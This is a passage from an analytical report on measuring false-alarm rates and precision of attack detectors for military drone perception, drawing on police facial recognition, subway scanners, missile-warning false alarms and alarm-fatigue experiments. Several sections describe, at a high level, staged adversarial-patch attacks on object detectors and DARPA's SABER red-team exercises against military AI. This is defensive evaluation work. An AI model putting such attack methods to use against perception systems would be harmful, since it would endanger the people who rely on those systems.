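Suppose a trial collects 300,000 frames from 100 flights, 3,000 per flight, and none raises a false alarm. If frames from the same flight have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of about 301, to roughly 1,000 independent frames. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate then rises from 0.001% to 0.3%.

| Correlation within a flight | Effective number of frames | 95% upper limit with no false alarms |
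|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| 0.001 | 75,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 9,700 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Longer flights hardly help. At five frames a second, a 3,000-frame flight lasts ten minutes. If each of the 100 flights lasted an hour, the trial would have 1.8 million frames, but with a correlation of 0.1 they would still be equivalent to only about 1,000 independent frames. The effective number of frames cannot exceed the number of flights divided by the correlation, so showing a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 30,000 flights.

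This correction is approximate because it assumes that any two frames in a flight are equally correlated, although neighbouring frames are more alike than frames half an hour apart. It also assumes that flights are independent, which isn't true of ten flights through the same fog. A trial with no false alarms gives no information about the correlation, so the engineer must estimate it from another trial or from a looser threshold. Counting flights instead of frames removes the need to estimate the correlation within a flight. If none of 100 independent flights has a false alarm, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 3% of such flights would have one.

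Alemayehu and colleagues measured how much dependence matters in their network data. Their detector works on overlapping windows of 16 records, so neighbouring windows share 15 records. They resampled the results in blocks of consecutive windows and compared the resulting error margin with the usual one. In one dataset, 469,029 windows were equivalent to only about 25,000 independent ones. In a test on a separate day's traffic, 306,051 windows were equivalent to about 1,900.

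False alarms may also cluster in a few recordings. In another test by Alemayehu and colleagues, the detector wrongly flagged 259 of 42,623 benign windows, or 0.61%. If the windows were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.5% to 0.7%. Resampling whole files instead widened it to 0.16% to 1.78%, because most of the false alarms came from a few of the 17 files. A drone trial should resample whole flights, or whole days if the weather matters most. Resampling can't give a useful interval if the trial had no false alarms, because every resample would also have none.

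### False alarms per flight hour

The number of false alarms per hour is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of benign inputs per hour. At 40 tracks an hour and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,500, a drone would raise one false alarm about every 262 flight hours. The fleet makes 2,500 one-hour flights a week, so it would raise nine or ten false alarms a week.

A trial can also measure this frequency directly. If no false alarms occur in *T* hours of independent flying, the 95% upper limit is 3/*T* per hour, so 300 hours without a false alarm would give an upper limit of one per 100 hours. For trials with some false alarms, the numbers in the earlier table apply, with hours in place of inputs.

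Even a low false-alarm rate per test can produce many false alarms if the test runs often. The swarm in Park and Yoo's simulation tests ten seconds of data at a time, and in one experiment it repeats the test every second, or 3,600 times an hour. At the original rate of 1 in 512, it would raise about seven false alarms an hour. Park and Yoo therefore lowered the rate to 1 in 3,600 for that experiment, which gives about one an hour. Successive tests share nine of their ten seconds of data, so the false alarms would tend to come in bursts. This doesn't change the average number of alarms, but there would be fewer separate incidents.

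The network detector makes 340 decisions a second, so a false-positive rate of 0.61% means about 7,400 false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold reduced this to 313 an hour, while the share of missed attacks rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%.

### Deciding whether an alarm was false

At the front, nobody may know whether a flagged track was an attack. Mislabelling these tracks distorts the measured false-positive rate most for good detectors. Suppose the fleet's detector has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,500 and catches 95% of attacks. In a week with 100,000 tracks and ten attacks, it raises about 9.5 false alarms and 9.5 true ones. If the checkers labelled every attack as benign, the measured false-positive rate would be about double the real one.

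The alarms alone can't show which of them are false, because the detector classified every one as an attack. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had an independent record for comparison. In their example from finance, a program scanned US share-index futures for sudden price moves to identify economic announcements, and official calendars showed when announcements had actually occurred.

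| Where the program searched | Share of searched windows with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting days | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 91% |
| Sixth to sixteenth business days | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Averaging the precision on meeting days and first Fridays would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the other business days, whereas Bayes' theorem predicted 17.7%. Every window on the meeting days contained an announcement, so those days provided no data on false positives.

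Armies have no record of enemy deceptions to compare alarms against. To check an alarm, they could film the same truck from a second drone at another angle, ask troops nearby, or examine the truck if they capture it. Many alarms will remain unresolved, and the trial should report them separately. If 40 alarms include 5 confirmed attacks, 25 confirmed false alarms and 10 unresolved cases, precision is between 12.5% and 37.5%.

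On flights over a training area at home, every input is almost certainly benign. But the area may have no burnt-out lorries, improvised armour or battlefield smoke, the sort of hard negatives that could set off the detector. A careful tester would fly both there and at the front. The home flights give clean labels, and a large difference in alarm rate between the two places would show which alarms need the closest checks.

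### What staged attacks can measure

Real attacks are too rare to estimate a detection rate from, so testers must stage their own. If the detector catches all of 20 independent staged attacks, the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is 86%. Twenty frames of one truck carrying an adversarial patch would not justify that figure, because the frames are not independent.

A field trial's result applies only to the kinds of attack and the conditions tested. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes tests with printed patches on cars, filmed from the air in a car park and a side street. The researchers measured how much of an object detector's confidence remained with the patch in place, so lower values mean a stronger attack. For one type of patch in the car park, the results were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746, depending on the vehicle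 and the light. This type generally worked better in the physical tests, but another had worked best in digital tests, so a tester who staged only the best digital attack would have missed the greater threat.

Physical tests can also reveal false positives that digital tests miss. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested defences on footage of 30 types of printed patch, filmed at several distances, angles and light levels. A defence called PAD had done well on digital images, but in the physical test it often mistook people for patches. The test had only 540 frames, all with patches in view, so it doesn't show how often this mistake would occur in ordinary footage.

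Like balanced laboratory data, staged attacks can't reveal the base rate, because the tester decides how many there are.

### Reporting precision as a curve

Engineers can estimate the false-positive rate from a field trial and the detection rate from staged attacks, but the base rate remains uncertain, so a report should plot precision over a range of plausible base rates. Suppose the fleet's trial finds five false alarms on 100,000 independent benign tracks, a rate of 0.005% with an upper limit of 0.0105%. Staged attacks give a detection rate of 80%, and the engineers think a new enemy pattern might cut it to 40%.

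| Base rate | Precision at measured rates | At the upper limit for false positives | At that limit, with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62% | 43% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 88% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The table shows where better information would be useful. If attacks affect at least one track in 100, most alarms are true whichever column of rates is right. At one in 10,000, whether most are true depends on all three rates. An engineer who needs a single number can give the base rate at which half the alarms would be true. This is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the detection rate, or about 1 in 16,000 at the measured rates.

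Alemayehu and colleagues report the precision of their network detector at three assumed attack rates. With the threshold set for a target false-positive rate of 1%, precision would be 14% if 0.1% of traffic were attacks, 62% if 1% were, and 90% if 5% were. With a stricter threshold, it would be 79%, 97.5% and 99.5%. They recommend the stricter threshold because the looser one would overwhelm a team with false alarms at all three rates.

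### What changes the rate after the trial

Fog may raise an attack detector's false-positive rate even if the perception system can handle the fog. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes tests of monitors for software that helps aircraft land by camera. One monitor, which flagged unfamiliar images, was good at rejecting those with added fog or sensor noise, but it also rejected some images that the landing software could have handled. An attack detector that reacts to unfamiliar images would probably raise similar false alarms in the first snow of winter.

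A new place can have a similar effect. Rashidi's surveillance-video detectors produced even more false alarms on datasets they were not trained on. Sensor wear can also matter, since a scratch on the lens appears in every frame of every flight.

Some apparent changes in traffic come from the test data. One component of Alemayehu and colleagues' detector had a threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, but the rate was 45% on traffic from a separate day. They traced most of this to a file with records in random order, where windows labelled benign consisted mostly of attack records. The traffic itself may therefore have changed very little.

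After each successful run, Jadhav and colleagues' monitor raises its threshold if it gave a false alarm and lowers it slightly if it didn't. In simulation this kept the false alarm rate at 8% to 9%, close to the 10% target. But when the light and the objects changed together, the rate was between 19% and 37%.

The method also requires knowing after every run whether the robot succeeded, and a drone fleet rarely gets such clear feedback. When Jadhav and colleagues let failed runs adjust the threshold too, it rose so far that the monitor caught only 29% of failures, down from 94%. A fleet that treated unexplained alarms as false could raise its threshold in the same way, and each undetected attack would then make the next one harder to detect.

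A software update may change the score of every input, so the false-alarm rate from an old trial is no longer reliable. The fleet operator should keep its trial recordings and run each new version on them before release. This would catch a large increase in false alarms without a new field trial, but it can't show how the new version handles conditions missing from the recordings.

Many companies use separate software, called a drift detector, to warn them when their data change, but these warnings can also be false. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five drift detectors on census records, once a day for 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. One common method divides the data into ten bands and compares the share in each band with a reference. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 it averaged 1.6 alarms over the 30 days, and with 300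 it raised none. A threshold that suits a busy unit could therefore produce constant false alarms at one that films fewer vehicles.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated checks. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days. If it checks 14 independent measurements a day at that level, the chance is 51% on the first day alone. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it. Three of the detectors also raised false alarms on at most 0.6 days in 30, fewer than the 1.5 expected by chance from a 5% test. The warning about small batches is convincing, but the low rates for those three detectors may not hold elsewhere.

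### Military test programmes

DARPA is paying for realistic attacks on military AI through its SABER programme. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes plans for two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments of a week each. A team playing the enemy tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in one exercise and to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance in the other. The team may use printed patterns, hacking or electronic interference, and it gets no passwords or model files in advance.

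DARPA scores the attackers with this formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale up to 1, and the θs are weights. A quick, cheap and damaging attack scores highly. The formula has no term for false alarms because SABER tests attacks, not attack detectors. Its exercises could still help measure both error rates if someone ran a detector silently throughout. The attacks would give a detection rate, and the runs without attacks would give some benign data, but a few weeks at two sites would cover little of the variety a fleet would meet.

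DARPA's SABER programme is still young. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported in February that the defence company BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million SABER contract. DARPA says on its programme page, *SABER*, that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the Pentagon's operational test office, covers several steps of a good trial. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. The data should represent real operations and include some erroneous inputs. Programmes also need a plan for spotting changes that call for new tests. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as example metrics and lets programmes add others. Programmes testing an attack detector would need to add the false-positive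 rate and the number of false alarms per hour, because precision and accuracy both depend on how many attacks the testers put in the data.

Neither the SABER call for proposals nor the manual gives a measured false-alarm rate for an attack detector, and published rates from military field trials are hard to find. Researchers may have measured them in classified trials, in NATO research groups, or in DARPA's earlier GARD programme, which worked on defences against deceptive inputs.

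## Records of deployed alarm systems that look for rare events

Attack detectors have almost no published field record. However, police forces, transport authorities, armies and network security teams have reported what happened to the alarms from other systems that search large flows for rare targets. These systems are only analogies, because none of them detects attacks on a military perception system, and their error rates don't apply to drone video.

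### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist, mostly of wanted people. If a face scores above a similarity threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the pictures with the person and decides whether to stop them. The base rate is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist.

South Wales Police used such a system in Cardiff on 3 June 2017, when about 170,000 people were in the city for the Champions League football final. The force's data, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, show 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct and 2,297 were wrong, a precision of 7%. The false-positive rate is less certain, because some of the 170,000 people may never have passed a camera. If each person passed a camera once, the system wrongly flagged about 1.4% of them.

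In the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, the chief constable said that officers "did not take action" and that nobody was wrongly arrested. However, the Caerphilly Observer reports that the force sent officers after false alerts hundreds of times in the system's first few years, but never in the most recent five.

Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) evaluated the system for Cardiff University in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*. The system improved as the force changed the algorithm, but Biometric Update's *South Wales Police facial recognition system accuracy improving but in-the-wild results lag* reports confirmed match rates of only 26% and 22% in use, compared with 76% in a small field trial. These figures may not measure the same thing, because a trial with volunteers usually measures the detection rate,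 the share of volunteers the system recognises, whereas the share of alerts that officers confirm is the precision.

*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), by London's Metropolitan Police, reports 10 false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and 962 arrests. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. According to the South West Londoner, the force's deployment records show that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025, so precision rose from 12.5% to more than 99%.

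London's precision was higher than Cardiff's because its false-positive rate was about 4,000 times lower. At Cardiff's rate, the London cameras would have raised about 40,000 false alerts, and their precision would have been around 4%. A higher base rate does not explain the difference. If 0.56% of London's alerts were false, its ten false alerts imply about 1,800 alerts in all, or one correct alert for every 1,700 faces, compared with one for every 980 people in Cardiff.

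Part of that improvement may come from stricter thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a different supplier's system on video of 401 volunteers walking through London crowds. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55, the system recognised volunteers on 89% of their passes and had a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,700. At a threshold of 50, the false-positive rate exceeded 1 in 1,000 for the worst-affected demographic group, while at 61 and above there were no false alerts.

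British police guidance suggests a false-alert rate below 1 in 1,000 faces. With one correct alert per 1,700 faces, a system that only just met this limit would have a precision of 37%. If its false-alert rate were 1 in 5,700, its precision would be 77%.

The length of the watchlist also matters, because each name adds another chance of a mistaken match. The laboratory estimates that cutting the list from 18,000 names to 1,800 reduces the false-positive rate to a tenth, or about 1 in 57,000. If the people removed were as likely to walk past as those kept, the base rate would also fall to a tenth, and precision would stay the same. Shortening the list improves precision only if the police remove people who are less likely to walk past than those kept.

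The same kind of system can have a very low false-positive rate and still find nobody. British Transport Police began a pilot at London railway stations in February 2026. By June, the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The false-positive rate was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but the precision was zero. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of correct alerts, 330,000 faces would have produced about 190 correct alerts. It is impossible to tell from the alerts whether people on the watchlist rarely used those stations or the cameras missed them.

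Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) illustrates how much the base rate varies within one force. A one-day deployment in the city centre in January 2026 produced eight alerts on 7,397 faces. One at the airport the following week produced two on 12,113, less than a sixth of the city-centre rate. The force counted all ten alerts as correct. Over five deployments in December and January, it recorded 42 alerts, none of them false, but 14 led to no action.

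A record with no false alarms may also just reflect a small sample. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a set of official figures, includes three deployments at the port of Holyhead that scanned 3,571 faces in total and produced one alert, which was correct. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no false positives is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 1 in 1,200.

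False alerts may affect some groups more than others. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved black people. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force said this sample was too small to be statistically significant. Whether it is depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If 40% were, a system with equal error rates would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about 1% of the time. If 55% were, it would do so about 10% of the time. A false alert can also do more than delay someone for five minutes. The South West Londoner describes an earlier case in which officers held a man called Thompson for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents.

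### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested walk-through scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations for 30 days. They made 2,749 scans, with 118 false positives, and recovered 12 knives and no guns. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the false-positive rate as 4.29%. If each knife set off a separate alarm, precision was 12 of 130 alarms, or 9%. Precision was zero for guns, which the mayor had emphasised when he promoted the scanners.

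The police made about 91 scans a day, so there were about four false alarms a day across the trial. At an entrance with 20,000 passengers a day, the same rate would produce about 860 false alarms a day. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun and the scanner never missed one, officers would search about 430 people without guns for each person with one.

With so few scans, the lack of guns is weak evidence about the scanner. Even if one passenger in 1,000 had carried a gun, the chance that none of the 2,749 did would have been 6%. Passengers could refuse a search, and someone with a gun had good reason to, so the base rate among the people scanned may have been lower than among passengers generally. According to ABC News, the police did not disclose how many people refused, how long each screening took or how many officers it required.

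### The missile-warning false alarms of 1979–1980

The US missile-warning system mistakenly reported Soviet attacks several times in 1979 and 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Senate's Armed Services Committee and reported their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The system used infrared satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to then track the missile. Other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground could produce satellite readings that resembled a launch.

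Duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" when something needed checking. They held 3,703 routine ones from January 1979 to June 1980, about seven a day, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four events led to the next stage, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers. None reached the final stage, which would have involved the president.

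There was no attack in those 18 months, so the base rate was zero and no detector could have had a precision above zero. The false-alarm frequency is more informative, at about eight possible threats a month and one threat assessment every four or five months. The four threat assessments had quite different causes:

- In October 1979, a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a launch.
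- In November 1979, someone accidentally fed simulated data into the live computer system, which then displayed a mass attack.
- In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise launched four real missiles, and the predicted path of one looked unusual.
- In June 1980, a faulty chip put false missile counts into messages between command posts.

The November alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, he was about to telephone Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

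Hart and Goldwater report that at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command responsible for the warning, but it had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews started their engines while the command posts investigated. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles too.

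Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The posts could check the sensors because the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD. The false missiles appeared only on the line from NORAD, because the faulty chip was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. Other radars, including those that would track land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts could not have checked those radars' data in the same way.

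NORAD continuously sent test messages to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. The error recurred on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and added a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of attack. After the change, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first.

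Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false data. The GAO, Congress's audit office, told a congressional committee in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because starting bomber engines is a reaction to a false alarm but falls far short of launching an attack. The GAO put the price of the chip at 46 cents and the cost of the fixes at more than $16 million.

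The senators also asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The June alarms can't show whether the staff could have done so, because they only had to recognise that no attack was happening.

### Alerts in network security centres

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that handle alerts from an organisation's computers and networks. Fourteen of them agreed that their tools often produce false positives. In interviews with 21 practitioners at seven centres, analysts distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from *benign triggers*. A benign trigger correctly matches a rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. The analysts attributed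 most of their false positives to benign triggers. The participants may not be typical, because managers helped to recruit them.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues classified 14.4 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre, covering December 2020 to July 2022, with the help of the centre's analysts.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
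| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

If only successful attacks count, precision was about 0.01%, or one alert in 13,000. If failed attacks count too, it was at least 27%, or 51% if all the unknown alerts were also attacks. The same choice arises with a striped truck that the classifier recognises anyway. An analyst looking for damage will want the first figure, but the second is a better measure of how often the detector was right.

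Even the first figure mostly reflects a single incident. The 1,114 alerts came from three successful attacks in 20 months, and one compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of them.

Security tests by outside companies, failures of the logging system and websites that partner organisations hosted on the centre's machines caused about 94% of the benign triggers. Analysts can add such sources to a list of exceptions, but Yang and colleagues found this laborious because nobody had documented many of the legitimate scanners. Exceptions can also help an attacker avoid detection if he takes over one of the trusted machines.

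An automatic system blocked some sources and handled 45% of the alerts without human help. That left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. At Erbacher's rate of 12 checks an hour, checking them all would take more than 1,100 hours of work a day, so the team could not have examined most of them individually.

The centre's network monitoring also missed four of the 11 successful attacks that the centre confirmed between 2018 and 2022. Users or other tools found those four. The detection rate was therefore 64%, but with only 11 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 89%. The rate also excludes any attack that nobody found.

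A correct alert is useless if people ignore it. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A detection tool installed a few months earlier flagged the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security centre in Minneapolis, which did not act. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have distrusted the tool. Researchers have also studied this effect in controlled experiments.

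### Comparing the records

| System and period | Inputs screened | Alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff facial recognition, June 2017 | up to about 170,000 people | 2,470 | 173 | 7% |
| London facial recognition, 2024–2025 | over 3 million faces | about 1,800 | all but 10 | over 99% |
| Railway station pilot, 2026 | over 330,000 faces | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| New York subway scanners, 2024 | 2,749 scans | about 130 | 12 knives | 9% |
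| Missile warning, 1979 to mid-1980 | continuous watch | 147 possible threats | 0 | 0% |
| Supercomputing centre, 2020–2022 | not counted | 14.4 million | 1,114 from successful attacks | 0.01% |

The London system is the clear exception to the pattern of mostly false alarms. Its base rate was low, but its false-positive rate was about 1 in 300,000, well below the 1 in 95,000 that the drone fleet would need for 90% precision. An alarm can therefore be precise even when its targets are rare. However, London's task is easier than attack detection in one important respect, because the police have a photograph of each person they are looking for. An attack detector may have to recognise a pattern that nobody has seen before, which is closer to what the missile-warning and network systems had to do.

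The cause of false alarms affects what an operator can do about them. In the missile-warning and network cases, many had identifiable, recurring causes, such as a falling rocket body, a bad chip or a routine security test. Facial recognition errors look more like chance resemblances, but they can recur too. In the National Physical Laboratory's test at a threshold of 55, with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers triggered false alerts. Each volunteer walked past about ten times, so the laboratory's estimated rate implies that those three triggered about seven false alerts between them. Someone who resembles a wanted person will probably keep setting off the same camera, much as an odd tarpaulin might keep setting off a drone's detector. The estimate of 1 in 5,700 is also less certain than it appears, because it depends on so few faces.

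Organisations with embarrassing results have less reason to publish them. New York's police released their figures about two months after the trial ended, and only hours after City & State's *The NYPD piloted weapon scanners in subways two months ago* (2024) reported that they were withholding them. Most of the missile-warning figures became public because the Senate asked for an investigation, but NORAD had kept no records of false messages from computer or communications faults before June 1980 and could only estimate that there were two or three a year. Yang and colleagues note that security centres rarely share their data. The published cases could therefore be better or worse than average, because results are more likely to become public when a scandal prompts an investigation or an organisation wants to publicise a success.

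Missed targets are even harder to count. Police cannot tell how many people on a watchlist walked past unrecognised, and New York's police would know of a missed gun only if they found it some other way. The National Physical Laboratory got its 89% figure by testing volunteers on sunny days and asking them not to look down at their phones, but a wanted person who knows about the cameras might look down deliberately.

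## Experiments on operators whose alarms are usually false

The security staff at Target may have ignored a correct alert because they distrusted the tool that raised it. After many false alarms, people respond to new ones more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. In a typical experiment, volunteers do two tasks at once, with an imperfect alarm to help with one of them. The experimenter varies the alarm's precision, which psychologists call its positive predictive value.

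### Slow responses and ignored alarms

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had volunteers perform a tracking task while waiting for warnings, with bonuses and penalties based on tracking accuracy and response speed. At high precision, people responded quickly. At middling to low precision, responses were either fast or slow, with few in between. According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, most responses were fast at a precision of 39% or more and slow at 25%, the lowest level Getty and colleagues tested.

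Other experiments measured how often people responded to alarms at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 undergraduates do a demanding computer task while cockpit alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to all of them or none. Bliss (1993) also reported in his earlier dissertation on the experiment, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

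Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Someone who responds at random to 25% of alarms, when 25% are true, makes the right decision 62.5% of the time and catches a quarter of the real events. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would catch all the real events.

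Manzey and colleagues isolated the effect of the base rate in four experiments, in which 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic to order chemicals and decided whether to rework each container of product after an alarm system marked it red or green. The system always had a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40%. The experimenters changed only the share of bad containers, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

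In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, students whose alarms had a precision of 10% acted on only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms had a precision of 70% or 90% acted on nearly all of them. Individuals differed widely at low precision, although the averages resembled probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or lower, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all. A commander who knows only that drone crews act on a sixth of their alarms on average therefore can't tell whether every crew acts on some alarms or most crews act on none.

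### When people can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues then let students open an image that always showed whether the container was bad. Checking took time away from the arithmetic.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Usual response at 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | no check possible | 1 | ignored it |
| 2 | 80 | about 8 seconds | 1 | checked it |
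| 3 | 60 | about 14 seconds | 1 | checked it |
| 4 | 60 | about 8 seconds | 2 | ignored it |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when precision was 10%, but on only 82% when precision was 70%, because they followed many of the more precise alarms without checking. At precisions of 50% or lower, the checks led students to complete about 19% fewer chemical orders than those in the first experiment.

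Making the check longer made little difference, but adding a third task brought back the cry-wolf effect at 10% precision. At 30% precision, even the busiest students still checked most alarms.

This is encouraging for the drone fleet, but the officer's checks would be much harder than the students'. At Erbacher's rate, each check would take nearly forty times as long as in the second experiment. A second view of a truck may also leave the officer unsure, whereas the image the students used to check was always accurate.

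*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks with an imperfect aid. For every ten-percentage-point increase in precision, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about seven points, and the share they checked fell by about five. Below roughly 70% precision, people checked alarms more often than they followed them without checking. The figures on checking come from only three publications, so the 70% threshold is approximate.

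### False alarms compared with misses

A detector can lose an operator's trust by raising false alarms or by missing attacks. Joachim Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) distinguishes *compliance*, acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, carrying on with other work when there is no alarm. On his account, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

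In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a study for the US Army, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran an experiment with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and pressed a key if a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid, and the others had aids that made different kinds of error.

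| Aid | Failures it caught | Precision | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.42 s |
| Many false alarms | 100% | 56% | 1.91 s |
| Many misses | 20% | 100% | 0.88 s |

The aid with false alarms detected every failure. Yet the students who used it responded more slowly than those with no aid and were worse at telling failures from normal readings. They also tracked the target less well before any alarm sounded, probably because they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

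Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested student pilots with warnings of nearby aircraft. The pilots did better when false alarms outnumbered misses four to one than when the two were equally common. Differences in error rates may explain part of the disagreement, since Dixon and colleagues' aid gave a false alarm in 80% of the trials without a failure. Their study does not show that designers should always accept more misses to avoid false alarms.

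*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports the experiment closest to the drone example. Volunteers flew a simulated drone, searched the ground, and monitored the aircraft's systems with an aid that was right 60% of the time. They took longer to look at the systems after an alert if the aid's errors were false alarms, and spent less time looking at the ground if its errors were misses. An attack detector with many false alarms might similarly make an officer slower to look at a suspect truck.

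### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies in 2007 to find out when an imperfect aid is worse than none. According to Schuler, an aid improved people's performance if it was right more than about 70% of the time and worsened it if it was right less often. The aid's reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in results. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* later found a similar pattern. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's judgments, but one that was right 60% of the time did not.

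The 70% threshold refers to accuracy, not precision. The two can be almost the same in a laboratory where half the trials contain a target, but they are very different for the drone fleet's detector. It classifies 99% of tracks correctly, far above the threshold, yet only 0.9% of its alarms are true. The threshold therefore can't be used to predict whether an attack detector will help its operators.

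Schuler notes that his own crossing point, where people switch from checking alarms to following them, is also near 70%. But his figure is a precision (the share of alarms that are true), so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### People miss rare targets

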